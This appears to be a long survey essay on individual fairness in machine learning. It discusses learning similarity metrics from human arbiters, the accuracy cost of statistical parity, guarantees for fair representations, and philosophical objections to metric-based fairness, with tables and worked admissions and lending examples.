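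The main measure, ζ, compares a network's error on each person with its error on a counterpart who is close under the metric but whom the network treats much worse. A value near 1 means the error is barely higher on these counterparts. The values under the learned and true metrics differed by at most 0.6% in 13 of 14 settings, but by 6.2% in the crime data.

An appendix also reports a measure closer to the original Lipschitz condition, the largest ratio of the gap between two people's outcomes to the distance between them. The table shows five of the settings.

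| Records | ζ, learned metric | ζ, true metric | Largest ratio, learned metric | Largest ratio, true metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, mildly correlated | 0.999 | 1.002 | 13.6 | 26.1 |
| Employment | 1.000 | 0.998 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| Credit card default | 0.998 | 1.003 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Diabetes | 1.001 | 1.000 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Crime in communities | 1.110 | 1.183 | 6.2 | 5.9 |

Across all 14 settings, the largest ratios differed by 1% to 160%. Olson and colleagues attribute this to the maximum being unstable, since it can depend on a single pair of people who are very close together. That is a fair reason to prefer ζ as a summary, but individual fairness is a requirement on every pair. In the first row, the worst violation found with the learned metric would have been only about half the true one.

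The close agreement in ζ is also weaker evidence than it seems. A network that gives everyone the same output has a ζ of exactly 1 under any metric. Most of the values are so close to 1 that a badly estimated metric might have produced much the same result. Training another set of networks with a deliberately wrong metric would have tested this. The direct comparison between the learned and true matrices is better evidence that the algorithm works.

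Even that comparison covers only arbiters who answer exactly as the model assumes. The records came from real datasets, but no person judged who was similar, and the "true" metrics had no connection to employment, credit or health.

### Errors and disagreements

The three studies differ mainly in what they assume about the arbiter:

| | Ilvento | Wang and colleagues | Olson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
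| Answers used | Triplets and some numerical distances | Ratings of risk | Triplets |
| Mistakes | None, or limited in size | No explicit model | Random, and rarer for clear cases |
| Form of the metric | Any that obeys the triangle inequality | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, based on a few weighted sums |
| Scale of the distances | Set by the numerical answers | Set by the algorithm | Set by how reliable the answers are |
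| Human participants | None | 20 | None |

Neither Ilvento's main results nor the Bradley-Terry model allows for arbiters who hold different views. Disagreement and random mistakes have different effects, so a model that includes random mistakes does not account for disagreement.

Suppose half the arbiters compare applicants only by grades and the other half only by test scores, and each group gives its attribute a weight of 4 in the squared distance. Applicant j differs from applicant i only by one point in grades, and applicant k differs from i only by one point in test score. The first group judges k more similar to i 98% of the time, and the second group chooses j equally often. The combined answers split evenly, so the algorithm puts j and k at the same distance from i.

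If k is replaced with someone identical to i, the first group picks this person over j 98% of the time, while the second group sees no difference and guesses, so 74% of all the answers pick this person. A weight of about 1.05 on both grades and test scores fits all of these answers. Neither group weights grades and test scores this way, and 1.05 is well below 2, the average of the two groups' weights. Collecting more answers would only make the estimate of this compromise more precise.

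Ilvento's algorithms don't resolve disagreement among arbiters. She calls such disagreement "a feature, not a bug" and would worry about any system in which arbiters never disagreed. Arbiters may disagree because they know different groups of applicants well, or because the way the system presents the records has misled some of them. In such cases, she recommends that they discuss the specific people they disagree about, which she expects to be more productive than arguing about principles or group statistics. If society has no shared view of who is similar, she thinks a fair procedure may be a better goal than a metric.

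When arbiters disagree only slightly, she suggests learning a separate submetric for each and using the smallest distance for each pair. The result satisfies every arbiter, up to the usual error, but distances can only fall as more arbiters join, so a single arbiter who considers everyone alike would force identical treatment for all. Keeping the submetrics separate also lets the data owner add or remove an arbiter later without starting again, although the arbiters can't share the work of answering.

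Taking the smallest distance gives every arbiter a veto. The adjustable threshold in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* allows less extreme rules, because the share of the panel that must object to a pair can range from one member to everyone. The choice of threshold determines whose judgement prevails, and collecting more answers cannot settle it.

### What a test with real arbiters would need

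A useful test would be to ask people directly about similar treatment, without paying them for predicting outcomes. Shah asked in this way and fitted a Mahalanobis distance to the annotators' majority votes. The people who later judged acceptable gaps in risk scores saw only pairs that this distance had classed as similar, and they read in the instructions that the first survey had confirmed the similarity. Asking them whether they agreed would have tested the distance on new people.

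Dorner and colleagues came closer to such a test, though with texts rather than people. They generated pairs of online comments that differed in the demographic group mentioned, and asked crowdworkers whether a toxicity filter should treat the two alike. The workers agreed with more than 75% of the proposed pairs. Some pairs that look parallel don't deserve the same treatment. For example, calling a film "so gay" is harmful in a way that calling it "so old" is not. Dorner and colleagues trained a language model on some of the answers to predict the rest, then asked workers about the pairs with the least certain predictions. They settled disagreements by majority vote, so they measured success by agreement with the majority.

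To separate mistakes from disagreement, researchers would have to ask the same arbiter some questions more than once and ask some questions of every arbiter. In the example of grades and test scores, an arbiter who answered the question about j and k twice would give the same answer about 96% of the time, while two randomly chosen arbiters would agree only half the time. If everyone shared one metric and the even split came from random mistakes, an arbiter's second answer would also match the first only half the time. The repeated questions would also show how well any algorithm could, at best, predict an arbiter's answers.

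The number of questions would have to be manageable. Collecting 840,000 triplets would take about 1,700 people at 500 answers each, and their disagreements would become part of the data. The order of the questions matters too. Ilvento warns that comparing many people with the same representative may anchor an arbiter's judgement, yet her sorting procedure does this. She also proposes asking arbiters whether race or gender should affect a particular answer. If they say no, other arbiters could answer the same question with that information hidden or changed, to test whether it influenced the answers.

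Finally, researchers would need to evaluate the decisions separately for each arbiter, using people and questions that the algorithm had not seen. In the example, two applicants with the same grades whose test scores differ by one point are about 1.0 apart under the pooled metric, but the arbiters who look only at grades put them at distance zero. A classifier could satisfy the pooled metric while giving these applicants different chances of a place, and half the arbiters would call that unfair.

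## What can be proved about the limits

Better questions and more arbiters could improve a learned distance, but some limits hold no matter how well the distance is learned. The simplest limit concerns statistical parity, which LFR's training objective rewards.

### The price of parity

Call the share of a group's members who have the good outcome in the records its base rate. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a decision rule satisfies statistical parity, then

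error rate in group 0 + error rate in group 1 ≥ difference between the base rates.

If 20% of a group's members repay their loans and a bank approves 30% of them, the bank must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. In general, a group's error rate is at least the gap between its approval rate and its base rate. Under parity, both groups have the same approval rate, which can't be close to both base rates if those are far apart. The two groups' error rates therefore add up to at least the difference between their base rates. This holds however the rule was produced, so it applies to every fair representation.

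In the Adult census data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have a high income. Under exact parity, the error rates for men and women must therefore sum to at least 0.197, so at least one of them must be about 0.099 or more.

Even a rule based on everyone's actual income would have to make these errors to reach parity. It could wrongly predict a high income for 19.7% of women, which gives an overall error rate of 6.4% because women make up about a third of the data. Or it could wrongly predict a low income for 19.7% of men, which gives an overall error rate of 13.3%. Both options meet the bound exactly, but a vendor that minimizes overall error would put all the errors on women, the smaller group.

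In a longer version under the same title, Zhao and Gordon (2022) construct a randomized rule that is as accurate as parity allows, given the best possible unconstrained predictor for each group. For more than two groups, the bound has no simple formula, but a linear program can compute it.

If parity holds only approximately, the bound falls by the remaining gap between the groups' approval rates. For a vendor that sees only the prototypes drawn by LFR on Adult, that gap is at most 0.0135, so the vendor's error rates for men and women must sum to at least 0.18.

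Zhao and Gordon also trained neural networks on Adult, with an adversary trained to predict gender from the last hidden layer. The last column below shows their bound applied to each result.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Gap in predicted high incomes | Lower bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
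| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

Raising the weight from zero to 5 removed most of the gap and added less than one percentage point to the overall error. Raising it to 50 added another 3.5 points to the error and hardly changed the gap. The theorem can't explain the second increase in error, since the bound rose by only 0.004. An ordinary predictor already makes more errors than the bound requires, so the bound rules out a perfect predictor but can't be used to estimate how much parity will increase error in practice.

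The bound is zero, and so imposes no limit, if the base rates are equal. It matters less if the records are unreliable, because every departure from them counts as an error. If employers underpaid women, part of the 0.197 difference reflects the underpayment, and a lender that uses income to judge applicants may have good reason to depart from the records.

Zhao and Gordon also found that hiding group membership brings the groups' error rates closer together if outcomes are nearly predictable and the best decision rule is nearly the same for both groups. These conditions may not hold on the Adult dataset, where the difference between the error rates fell only from 0.115 to 0.112 at the highest weight.

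Individual fairness limits accuracy in a similar way. Suppose a metric puts two people at distance 0.1, and one repaid a loan while the other defaulted. Their predictions can differ by at most 0.1, so the errors on the two people sum to at least 0.9. For two groups, the gap in outcomes under a Lipschitz rule is at most the Earthmover distance between them. If a learned metric puts the men and women in Adult at an Earthmover distance of 0.05, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 0.147. A data owner who compares learned metrics by how accurate the resulting predictors are will therefore tend to favour metrics that keep the groups apart.

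### What a data owner can promise about a vendor

The bound above limits how well any rule can do, but a data owner also needs to know how much harm a vendor could do with the released records. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2018) adds a regulator to the original framework. For example, a credit bureau could transform the records, a bank could use them to make decisions, and a government authority could check the bureau's guarantees. The bureau doesn't need data on the outcomes the bank wants to predict.

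Their guarantee for groups treats every approval rule as a guess about group membership, with "approve" meaning "belongs to group 1". The balanced error rate (BER) of this guess is the average of its error rates in the two groups. The gap between the groups' approval rates is exactly 1 − 2 × BER, so the vendor that can create the largest gap is also the best guesser:

largest possible gap = 1 − 2 × lowest possible BER.

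If nobody can guess group membership with a balanced error rate (BER) below 0.45, no vendor can create a gap above 0.10. This bound also covers nonlinear rules, whereas LFR's parity term does not when vendors receive whole assignment vectors.

The lowest possible balanced error rate (BER) is hard to find. A trained predictor shows only that a certain BER is achievable, and a stronger predictor might do better. In their experiments on the Adult and COMPAS data, McNamara and colleagues used a small neural network to approximate the best predictor. Their results are therefore only estimates of the largest gap, and the true value could be larger.

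A small gap also doesn't ensure a good ratio between approval rates, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "80 percent rule" concerns. Suppose one in a thousand members of group 1 has a released record that nobody in group 0 has, and the groups otherwise look the same. The largest possible gap is 0.001, but a vendor that approves only those people approves nobody from group 0. Preventing this requires a limit on how strongly any single record indicates a group. With groups of equal size, every vendor's approval rates satisfy the 80 percent rule only if no released record makes either group more than about 56% likely.

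The guarantee for individuals is much weaker. Suppose the transformation moves at most 5% of people by more than 0.02 under a given metric. If a rule was individually fair on the original records, applying it to the released ones keeps the gap between two people's outcomes within their original distance plus 0.04 for at least 90% of pairs. The bound adds 0.04 because each person can move by 0.02, and it can fail for up to 10% of pairs because either person may be among the 5% who move farther.

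But this proves only that the vendor could use a fair rule. If each person's released record is a fixed function of their original record, a vendor can approve one person and refuse another whenever their released records differ. To protect individuals from every vendor, the data owner would have to give identical records to any two people less than 1 apart, or assign records partly at random, as in the original framework.

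The two guarantees can also conflict. When McNamara and colleagues put more weight on hiding group membership, the transformation moved more people's records far from the originals, which weakens the guarantee for individuals.

The "cost of mistrust" is the loss from giving a vendor transformed records instead of trusting one party with the originals. It combines prediction errors with a penalty for group disparity. Leaving the penalty aside, suppose half of a bank's applicants have a 90% chance of repaying, the other half have a 70% chance, and the transformed records make them all look the same. The transformation causes no extra errors, because the bank would approve everyone anyway. If the second half have only a 30% chance, a bank with the original records refuses them and makes the wrong decision for 20% of all applicants. A bank that can't tell the two halves apart approves everyone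 and makes the wrong decision for 40%.

McNamara and colleagues prove that the cost is at most

(l_Y + λ l_S) × the average distance between original and released records.

Here l_Y and l_S limit how quickly the chance of repayment and the chance of group membership can change with distance, and λ is the weight on group disparity. The bound is useful when people who are close together have similar chances of repayment. That is good for prediction, but it doesn't show that those people deserve similar treatment.

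### New populations and new tasks

Lechner and colleagues prove that no useful representation can guarantee parity for every population, although Zemel and colleagues hoped in 2013 that one representation could serve many vendors. Any rule that approves some people and refuses others must approve someone in one group and refuse someone in the other. If half of a new population is like the first person and half is like the second, the gap between the groups' approval rates is 1.

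The proof assumes the worst-case population, and smaller changes do less damage. Suppose a vendor sees only prototypes drawn for its applicants, and each group's distribution over prototypes shifts by a statistical distance of at most 0.05. By the triangle inequality, the largest possible gap grows by at most 0.10. Starting from LFR's figure of 0.0135 on Adult, the gap would stay below 0.114. A data owner could therefore state in advance how much change the guarantee allows, and measure the actual change at each new bank branch.

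A change in the sizes of the groups does not break parity by itself, because parity compares rates within each group. Lechner and colleagues give the example of a training set with 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch with 80 and 37 applicants. Parity fails only if the mix of people within a group changes.

Their result about different tasks uses another fairness criterion, equalized odds. It requires qualified people to have the same chance of approval in both groups, and likewise for unqualified people. Suppose a university gives its mathematics and art departments the same representation, and each department can use it to predict perfectly who will succeed in its own subject. The mathematics department could also use it to admit people who would succeed in art. If 60% of the capable mathematicians in one group would succeed in art but only 20% of those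 in the other, the department would admit capable mathematicians at those rates, which violates equalized odds.

Lechner and colleagues prove that a representation can't prevent all such misuse if it allows perfect predictions for two different tasks and the groups' base rates differ in at least one of them. The proof treats the perfect rule for each task as a possible misuse in the other. Both rules can satisfy equalized odds only if the groups have equal base rates in both tasks. The published theorem overlooks one exception, when the tasks have opposite answers, such as predicting repayment and predicting default. A representation that reveals only the answer to one task would then allow perfect predictions for both and still prevent such misuse, even if base rates differ.

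The theorem concerns vendors that misuse the data, because a perfectly accurate rule for the intended task satisfies equalized odds. It also doesn't apply to statistical parity, which ignores whether people are qualified. If the population stays the same and vendors see only drawn prototypes, LFR limits the gap between groups for any task. The 2013 hope is therefore met in this restricted form, although the loss of accuracy depends on the task. Zhao and Gordon's bound is 0.197 for income on Adult, but would be zero for an outcome equally common among men and women.

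*Fair Representation* (2021) gives a more positive result for tasks unknown in advance. A suitable representation can approximately satisfy seven group fairness criteria at once, but it can satisfy them exactly only when they don't conflict.

Lechner and colleagues also show that the fairness of one attribute depends on which others a vendor sees. Suppose two yes-or-no attributes are each "yes" for half of each group, but they match for every member of one group and differ for every member of the other. Neither attribute alone reveals anything about group membership, but together they determine it. A regulator who reviewed learned feature weights one at a time could miss this and approve both attributes.

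### When only some distances are known

The results so far barely address learning the metric itself. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, 2018) considers a data owner who can ask experts for the distance between individuals in randomly sampled pairs. The answers may be noisy, and the metric can have any form.

If experts have judged only some pairs of people and we assume nothing about the metric's form, we can't guarantee individual fairness for every pair without treating nearly everyone alike. Suppose the experts have judged 5,000 of the 499,500 pairs among a thousand applicants. We can't infer anything about the other 99% from those judgments. Any of those pairs could be at distance zero, in which case fairness requires treating both applicants the same.

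Kim and colleagues therefore propose a weaker requirement, metric multifairness. The data owner chooses a collection of comparisons, each of which is a set of pairs, such as all pairs of one tenant and one homeowner. For every comparison in the collection, the rule must satisfy

average gap in treatment ≤ average distance + τ,

where τ is a small tolerance. If each comparison contained a single pair, this would be ordinary individual fairness with a tolerance.

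Whether a lender passes can depend on which groups are compared. Suppose 80% of group P and 20% of group Q are qualified for a loan, and the metric sets the distance between two people to 0 if they are both qualified or both unqualified, and to 1 otherwise. The average distance between a member of P and a member of Q is 0.68. A lender could give everyone in P a 68% chance of a loan, refuse everyone in Q, including its qualified members, and still pass a comparison of the two groups. If the collection also compares qualified members of P with qualified members of Q, the lender fails because the average distance between them is zero.

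The data owner doesn't have to know in advance which comparisons have small distances. It can include many sets that simple rules can describe, such as "income above $40,000 and no missed payments". The number of expert answers required grows roughly with

log(number of comparisons) / (γτ²),

where γ is the smallest share of the sampled pairs that any comparison contains. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore only doubles the number of answers, while halving the tolerance quadruples it.

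Kim and colleagues prove that this dependence on the number of comparisons is nearly unavoidable. An algorithm that guarantees multifairness with many fewer answers would have to make almost useless predictions. Computing time is another obstacle, because the algorithm must repeatedly search the collection for a comparison that the current rule violates. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method works for every large collection.

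The requirement protects many individuals in comparisons where the average distance is small. If the average distance and τ are both 0.01, the average gap is at most 0.02, so at most 10% of the pairs can have a gap above 0.20. The requirement doesn't give this protection to any pairs above that gap, to groups too small to appear often in the sample, or to groups that the recorded attributes can't identify, such as Ilvento's students who missed a year of school because of illness.

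The same algorithm can correct an existing model's predictions for a fixed list of people. An advertising platform could, for instance, adjust an advertiser's choices before showing the ads. The fairness guarantee would cover only the people on the list, and the platform would have to run the algorithm again for anyone else.

### Fairness for most pairs

Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, assume the opposite, that the data owner knows the whole metric but has seen only a sample of the population. Even then, a rule that treats every pair in the sample fairly may be unfair to people outside it.

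Rothblum and Yona require the gap in treatment between two people to be at most their distance plus a tolerance γ (a different quantity from the γ above), except for a small share α of pairs. A rule with few violations in a large sample will probably also have few in the population, provided the family of rules isn't too flexible. They pair each person in the sample with only one other so that the violations are statistically independent. Halving the margins they allow for sampling error in both α and γ requires about 16 times as many people.

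Suppose a bank has 10,000 applicants who are all at distance zero from one another. It refuses 50 of them for no reason and approves the rest. Just under 1% of random pairs contain one approved and one refused applicant, so the bank satisfies the requirement with α = 0.01. The 50 refused applicants could all come from the same village.

The requirement does protect larger groups. With α = 0.01, at most 2% of people can have violations with more than half the population, and at most 10% with more than a tenth of it. Unlike multifairness, the requirement applies to every large enough group, including groups nobody listed beforehand.

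Rothblum and Yona also show why perfect fairness can be too difficult to learn, even if the metric is known and a simple, perfectly accurate rule exists. Assuming that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, they construct two metrics that no efficient algorithm can tell apart. Under one metric, everyone is at distance 1 from everyone else, so any rule is fair. Under the other, each person has a hidden counterpart at distance 0 with the opposite label. A learner that must be fair under both has to treat the counterparts alike, so it does hardly better than guessing.

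Allowing a few violations removes the obstacle, because the hidden pairs are a tiny share of all pairs. But the accurate rule then treats every person differently from their counterpart, so a very low share of violations can still include one for everyone. Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that these metrics are contrived and suggest that perfect fairness may be feasible for more restricted kinds of metric.

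When a rule relies on a learned metric, its violations add to the metric's own errors. Suppose a rule breaks the fairness condition under the learned distance for 1% of pairs, and the learned distance exceeds the true one by more than 0.05 for another 2%. The rule is then fair under the true metric for at least 97% of pairs, with an extra tolerance of 0.05. Ilvento's guarantee for new people limits the share of random pairs with large errors, so it could provide the 2% figure. The result wouldn't identify the people in the remaining 3% of pairs.

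### What certified methods assume

Methods that certify their representations avoid some of these limits by adding assumptions. FARE can cover every vendor because it releases only a finite set of records. The best way to guess a person's group is then a lookup table with one entry per record, and a sample is enough to bound how well any such table could do. FRG allows a continuous representation, so its guarantee depends on the assumption that it has found the best way to guess. McNamara and colleagues faced the same difficulty with the lowest BER.

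Changes in the population remain a problem for both methods, and parity still limits accuracy. If the gap between gender groups on the Adult dataset is certified to be at most 0.04, the groups' error rates must still sum to at least 0.157. A certificate for the gap between groups also doesn't limit how differently a vendor treats two similar people.

To learn the distance between people whom no arbiter has compared, researchers have to assume something about the metric's form. The 2026 theorem of Olson and colleagues assumes a Mahalanobis distance based on a few weighted sums, so every answer from an arbiter gives information about the same sums. Kim and colleagues make no such assumption, so their approach could serve as a check. A data owner could train a rule with the learned distance, then ask experts about a new sample of pairs and test whether the average gap in treatment exceeds the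 average distance in any of the chosen comparisons.

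## Whether a learned distance can replace a policy judgement

Even with unlimited records and a metric of known form, someone has to decide which differences between people should count. Suppose Ida and Jonas apply to the same university. Ida scored 1400 on the admissions test after attending a well-funded school, and Jonas scored 1300 after attending a poor one. One metric uses the raw scores and counts each point of difference as 0.001, so the two are 0.10 apart. Another first adds 100 points to the score of everyone from a poor school, so the distance is zero. The first metric allows Ida's chance of admission to be up to 10 percentage points higher than Jonas's, while the second requires their chances to be equal.

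### Two histories behind the same records

Suppose the university has records of every past student's school, score and graduation result, and that students with the same score graduate equally often, whichever school they attended. These records are not enough to justify the face-value metric, because two different histories could have produced them. In one, the test measures ability correctly, and the whole distribution of ability is 100 points lower at poor schools. In the other, students from poor schools are as able as the rest, but poor schooling lowers their test scores by 100 points. Hardship at university, such as the need for a paid job, then reduces their chance of graduating by as much as a 100-point drop in ability would. Both histories give the same scores and the same graduation rate at every score, so no algorithm can use these records to determine which one occurred, however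 many students the records cover.

An experiment could help with part of the question. If the university paid for tutoring for a random group of applicants from poor schools and their scores rose by 100 points, that would show that schooling affects scores. But a supporter of the face-value metric could reply that tutoring had made them better students, and that a university should compare applicants as they are when they apply.

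Causal models don't remove the difficulty. Counterfactual fairness, proposed in 2017, requires that a person's outcome would have been the same if their race or gender had been different, as determined by a model of causes and effects. Dwork, Ilvento and colleagues (2020) point out in *Abstracting Fairness* that different causal models can fit the same data, and that a blatantly unfair rule can pass the test when paired with a contrived model.

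The university could decide that only predicting graduation matters and let the most accurate model determine which applicants are similar. *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (Eva, 2024) raises two problems with this. Equally accurate models can use different attributes. If one relies on test scores and another on essays, two applicants with equal scores and very different essays are close under the first model and far apart under the second. The chosen model must also be checked for fairness, and if that check is the Lipschitz condition, it requires another metric.

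Eva prefers a group criterion called base rate tracking, which requires the gap between two groups' average predictions to equal the gap between their actual rates. If 70% of students from well-funded schools graduate and 60% of those from poor schools do, the average predictions should differ by 10 percentage points. This avoids comparing individuals, but it uses the graduation rates as they are, so it requires the same gap under both histories. It also misses some unfairness within groups, since swapping the predictions of a strong and a weak applicant from the same group leaves the average unchanged. Eva would add other group criteria to catch such cases.

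### How records relate to people's qualities

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) traces disagreements like the one over Ida and Jonas to different assumptions about what records measure. It distinguishes a "construct space" of the qualities decision-makers would ideally use from an "observed space" of what they can measure. A university might care about grit, for example, but have only a survey in which applicants describe their own perseverance. The similarity metric belongs to the construct space, which nobody can observe.

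Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions that people use to fill this gap. "What you see is what you get" means that distances between people's records nearly match the distances between their true qualities. "We're all equal" means that the groups have nearly the same distribution of true qualities (the Earthmover distance between them is small), so large differences between the groups' records reflect biased measurement or unequal circumstances.

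If recorded distances are within 0.02 of the true ones, a rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition on the recorded distances nearly satisfies it on the true ones. Two people who are really 0.05 apart are at most 0.07 apart in the records, so their chances differ by at most 7 percentage points. But if the test understates Jonas's ability by 100 points, his true distance from Ida is zero, and a rule that is fair on the records can still give him a chance 10 percentage points lower than hers. Friedler and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee individual fairness without assuming that the records are accurate. Parity, by contrast, is justified if the groups really are equal, but otherwise it disadvantages the group with the better true qualifications.

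"On the (Im)possibility of Fairness" classifies Dwork and colleagues' original framework under "what you see is what you get", the assumption that records reflect people's true qualities. Without that assumption, the metric can't be known unless someone specifies how records relate to those qualities. This classification seems too strict, since Dwork and colleagues allowed for adjusted metrics in 2011 and mentioned admissions offices that add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students, though someone still has to choose how many points to add.

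"We're all equal" can also be a policy rather than a factual belief. A university may accept that Jonas is less prepared today and still decide that his school's failings shouldn't count against him. Friedler and colleagues, following Roemer, suggest that the choice depends on when in life the playing field should be level. Two universities that agree on every fact can therefore need different metrics.

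The learning methods have such assumptions built in. iFair's target distance treats every unprotected attribute as an accurate measure, while PFR links people who hold the same rank in different groups, which assumes that the groups are equal. LFR combines both assumptions, since its prediction term treats past outcomes as correct and its parity term makes the groups' representations more alike. Tests on held-out records can show how the balance between these terms affects accuracy and parity, but not which of Jonas's two possible histories is true.

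### Metrics with and without a correction

Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that these assumptions matter more than the choice between individual and group measures. Each assumption has a version of both:

| Assumed cause of the gap between groups | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Metric on unadjusted records | Equal calibration |
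| Unjust structures | Metric adjusted for group membership | Statistical parity |

Equal calibration means that, among people with the same predicted chance of success, the same share succeeds in each group. If Ida complains that she lost her place to Jonas, who had a lower score, the university's answer is that Jonas had more to overcome, whether it used parity or an adjusted metric. In a similar example from Binns, two people have equal exam scores, but one took the exam in a second language and may therefore be better qualified.

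His argument resolves the conflict of principle but not the mathematical one. Once the metric is fixed, the Lipschitz condition can still permit large gaps between groups, as in the earlier credit-score example. Adjusting scores by a group average is also crude. If everyone from a poor school gets 100 extra points, a student whose parents paid for tutoring gets the full correction, while a student who lost 200 points gets back only half. Binns makes a related criticism of individual fairness in general, that it still judges people by a generalization because it treats everyone with the same record alike. Someone who wants each case considered on its own merits may need a human reviewer or have to do without machine learning.

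Binns describes learned distances as a way to spare policymakers from specifying every distance themselves. In his lending example, however, the bank makes a moral judgement before any learning takes place. It finds that its clerks gave men more time to repay, and that women were more often single parents with unpredictable expenses. It decides that neither should count against future applicants, adjusts the women's records accordingly and then builds a metric. An algorithm trained on the original records would have counted the women's late payments against them.

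### Moral judgements in the metric

Fleisher argues that a policy judgement has to come before the metric. He describes two universities whose admissions systems both use race. One system favours white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores because the test may be biased and these students have less access to preparation. Each university can construct a metric under which its system satisfies the Lipschitz condition. Choosing between the metrics requires a prior judgement about which uses of race are fair, so individual fairness can't serve as a definition of fairness. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* likewise observes that defining an agreed metric seems to require solving a fairness problem first.

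Fleisher considers the reply that a metric is still useful for combining judgements people have already made. Once arbiters have settled some cases, the metric can extend their judgements to thousands of other people, and the Lipschitz condition can flag decisions that conflict with those judgements. He finds this promising for tasks where a coherent metric exists. FACE, EXPLORE and Ilvento's method can offer this kind of help, which would be valuable to a university with thousands of applicants.

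#### Biased arbiters

Fleisher objects that arbiters' mistakes may be systematic. Suppose each arbiter's estimate of a distance has a random error of about 0.20, and all of them overstate the distance between Black and white applicants by 0.10. Averaging 400 arbiters' estimates reduces the random error to about 0.01 but leaves the shared bias at 0.10. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives a simpler example. Repeated measurements with a good ruler average out to a person's true height, but heights reported on dating websites don't, because men exaggerate more often than women and by more.

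Fleisher acknowledges that moral philosophy also starts from fallible intuitions, which philosophers test against general principles, revising one or the other until the two agree. Arbiters could do something similar by discussing their answers, as Ilvento recommends. Fleisher also suggests checking the results with group fairness criteria, which can reveal a pattern that no single judgement shows. But those criteria depend on assumptions too, so a gap between groups is a reason to re-examine the metric but doesn't prove it is biased.

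#### Values without a common scale

Fleisher also objects that some values can't be traded off against one another, so no single number can combine them. An admissions committee can't choose between Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Their grades and test scores are equal. Claire then retakes the test and gains 20 points, which improves her application, but the committee still can't choose. If being unable to choose means that two applicants are equally far from an ideal student, Bridget must be as far from the ideal as Claire was both before and after the retest. That is impossible, because the higher score moved Claire closer to the ideal.

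The contradiction depends on treating indecision as exact equality. Individual fairness doesn't require ranking people by their distance from an ideal, because the metric only limits how differently they are treated. A metric that puts Bridget within 0.05 of both versions of Claire is compatible with the committee's indecision. Someone would still have to justify 0.05, and Fleisher's objection is stronger on that point, since charity work and science prizes have no common unit.

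Pairwise judgements avoid the need for a numerical distance. *Eliciting and Enforcing Subjective Individual Fairness*, an earlier version of the paper by Jung and colleagues, does not assume that the judgements fit any metric. With the one-directional answers described earlier, the committee could require that Claire do at least as well with the higher score as with the lower one, and leave Bridget unconstrained. Fleisher suggests replacing the metric with a partial ranking of similarity, though he notes that this would constrain decisions less.

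### Experts who cannot state their rule

People may agree that Ida and Jonas deserve the same chance without agreeing on a formula that produces this result. *Abstracting Fairness* examines how much such people could teach a computer. Dwork and colleagues imagine an expert, whom they call an oracle, who sees a complete decision rule and its context, such as a causal model, and accepts or rejects the rule without explaining why. Every yes-or-no rule defines a crude metric, in which the distance between two people is 0 if they get the same decision and 1 otherwise. A computer could list all the acceptable rules and obtain their metrics by showing the expert every possible rule in every context.

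This proves that extraction is possible but does not provide a practical method. There are over a million ways to accept or reject 20 applicants, and more ways for 300 applicants than there are atoms in the observable universe. Dwork and colleagues leave an efficient version to future work.

They also consider a less decisive expert, who has a sense of who should be treated alike but not of who should get the better outcome. If this expert pairs Ida with Jonas and Kim with Leo, admitting only Ida and Jonas is as acceptable as admitting only Kim and Leo. The computer can approximately recover the pairs, but not who should be admitted.

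The result also matters for interpretability, the effort to make models understandable to people. If an explanation lets a knowledgeable person tell fair rules from unfair ones, the same procedure can extract a rough metric from that person's judgements. Anyone who trusts experts to review models for fairness should therefore accept that those experts have at least an implicit metric. Dwork and colleagues see this as evidence for their conjecture that "a metric is always at the heart of fairness".

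That evidence is fairly weak, because every yes-or-no rule, even one that rejects everyone from a poor school, satisfies the Lipschitz condition under the crude metric it defines. The expert's verdict separates the fair rules from the others, and the metric only records that verdict. If the expert accepts some unfair rules, the procedure still works, but it extracts those errors too. If the expert accepts several rules that lead to different outcomes, someone has to choose among the metrics those rules define.

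### Publishing and disputing a learned distance

Institutions that refuse to learn a metric usually have one already, such as a credit score, and Dwork and colleagues argued in 2011 for making these existing metrics public. A formula written by hand can also contain a bad assumption. Jacobs and Wallach describe how Universal Credit, a British benefits system, measured income over a one-month period starting when a person applied. Someone who received monthly wages of £1,000 on 30 March and 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. Human Rights Watch could explain this error in a few sentences because the rule was simple. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should debate values openly, because mathematics makes such debates less accessible to the people a system affects.

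A list of feature weights can come close to the public, revisable metric that Dwork and colleagues had in mind in 2011. Jonas could see that each test point counts as 0.001 and that schooling doesn't count, and object. If the university then added a correction, anyone could calculate how it changed the distance between two applicants. The university would also have to publish how it scaled each attribute and, for LFR, the prototypes, because the weights alone don't determine how much an attribute counts.

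A distance on a deep embedding is much harder to examine, because a matrix like EXPLORE's has thousands of entries and there may be none that corresponds to schooling. Publishing the network and the matrix would make the metric public, but Jonas couldn't learn much by reading them. He could still test particular cases if the university let people enter two invented applications and see the distance between them. If two applications that differed only in the name of the school were 0.10 apart, he would have something concrete to dispute.

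Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that any failure of individual fairness should produce finite evidence. The Lipschitz condition meets this standard, because two people, the distance between them and their chances of admission are enough to prove a violation. But this evidence shows only that a decision rule violated the condition under the given metric. To challenge the metric, Jonas needs an argument about why schooling should matter and an authority that can change the distance.

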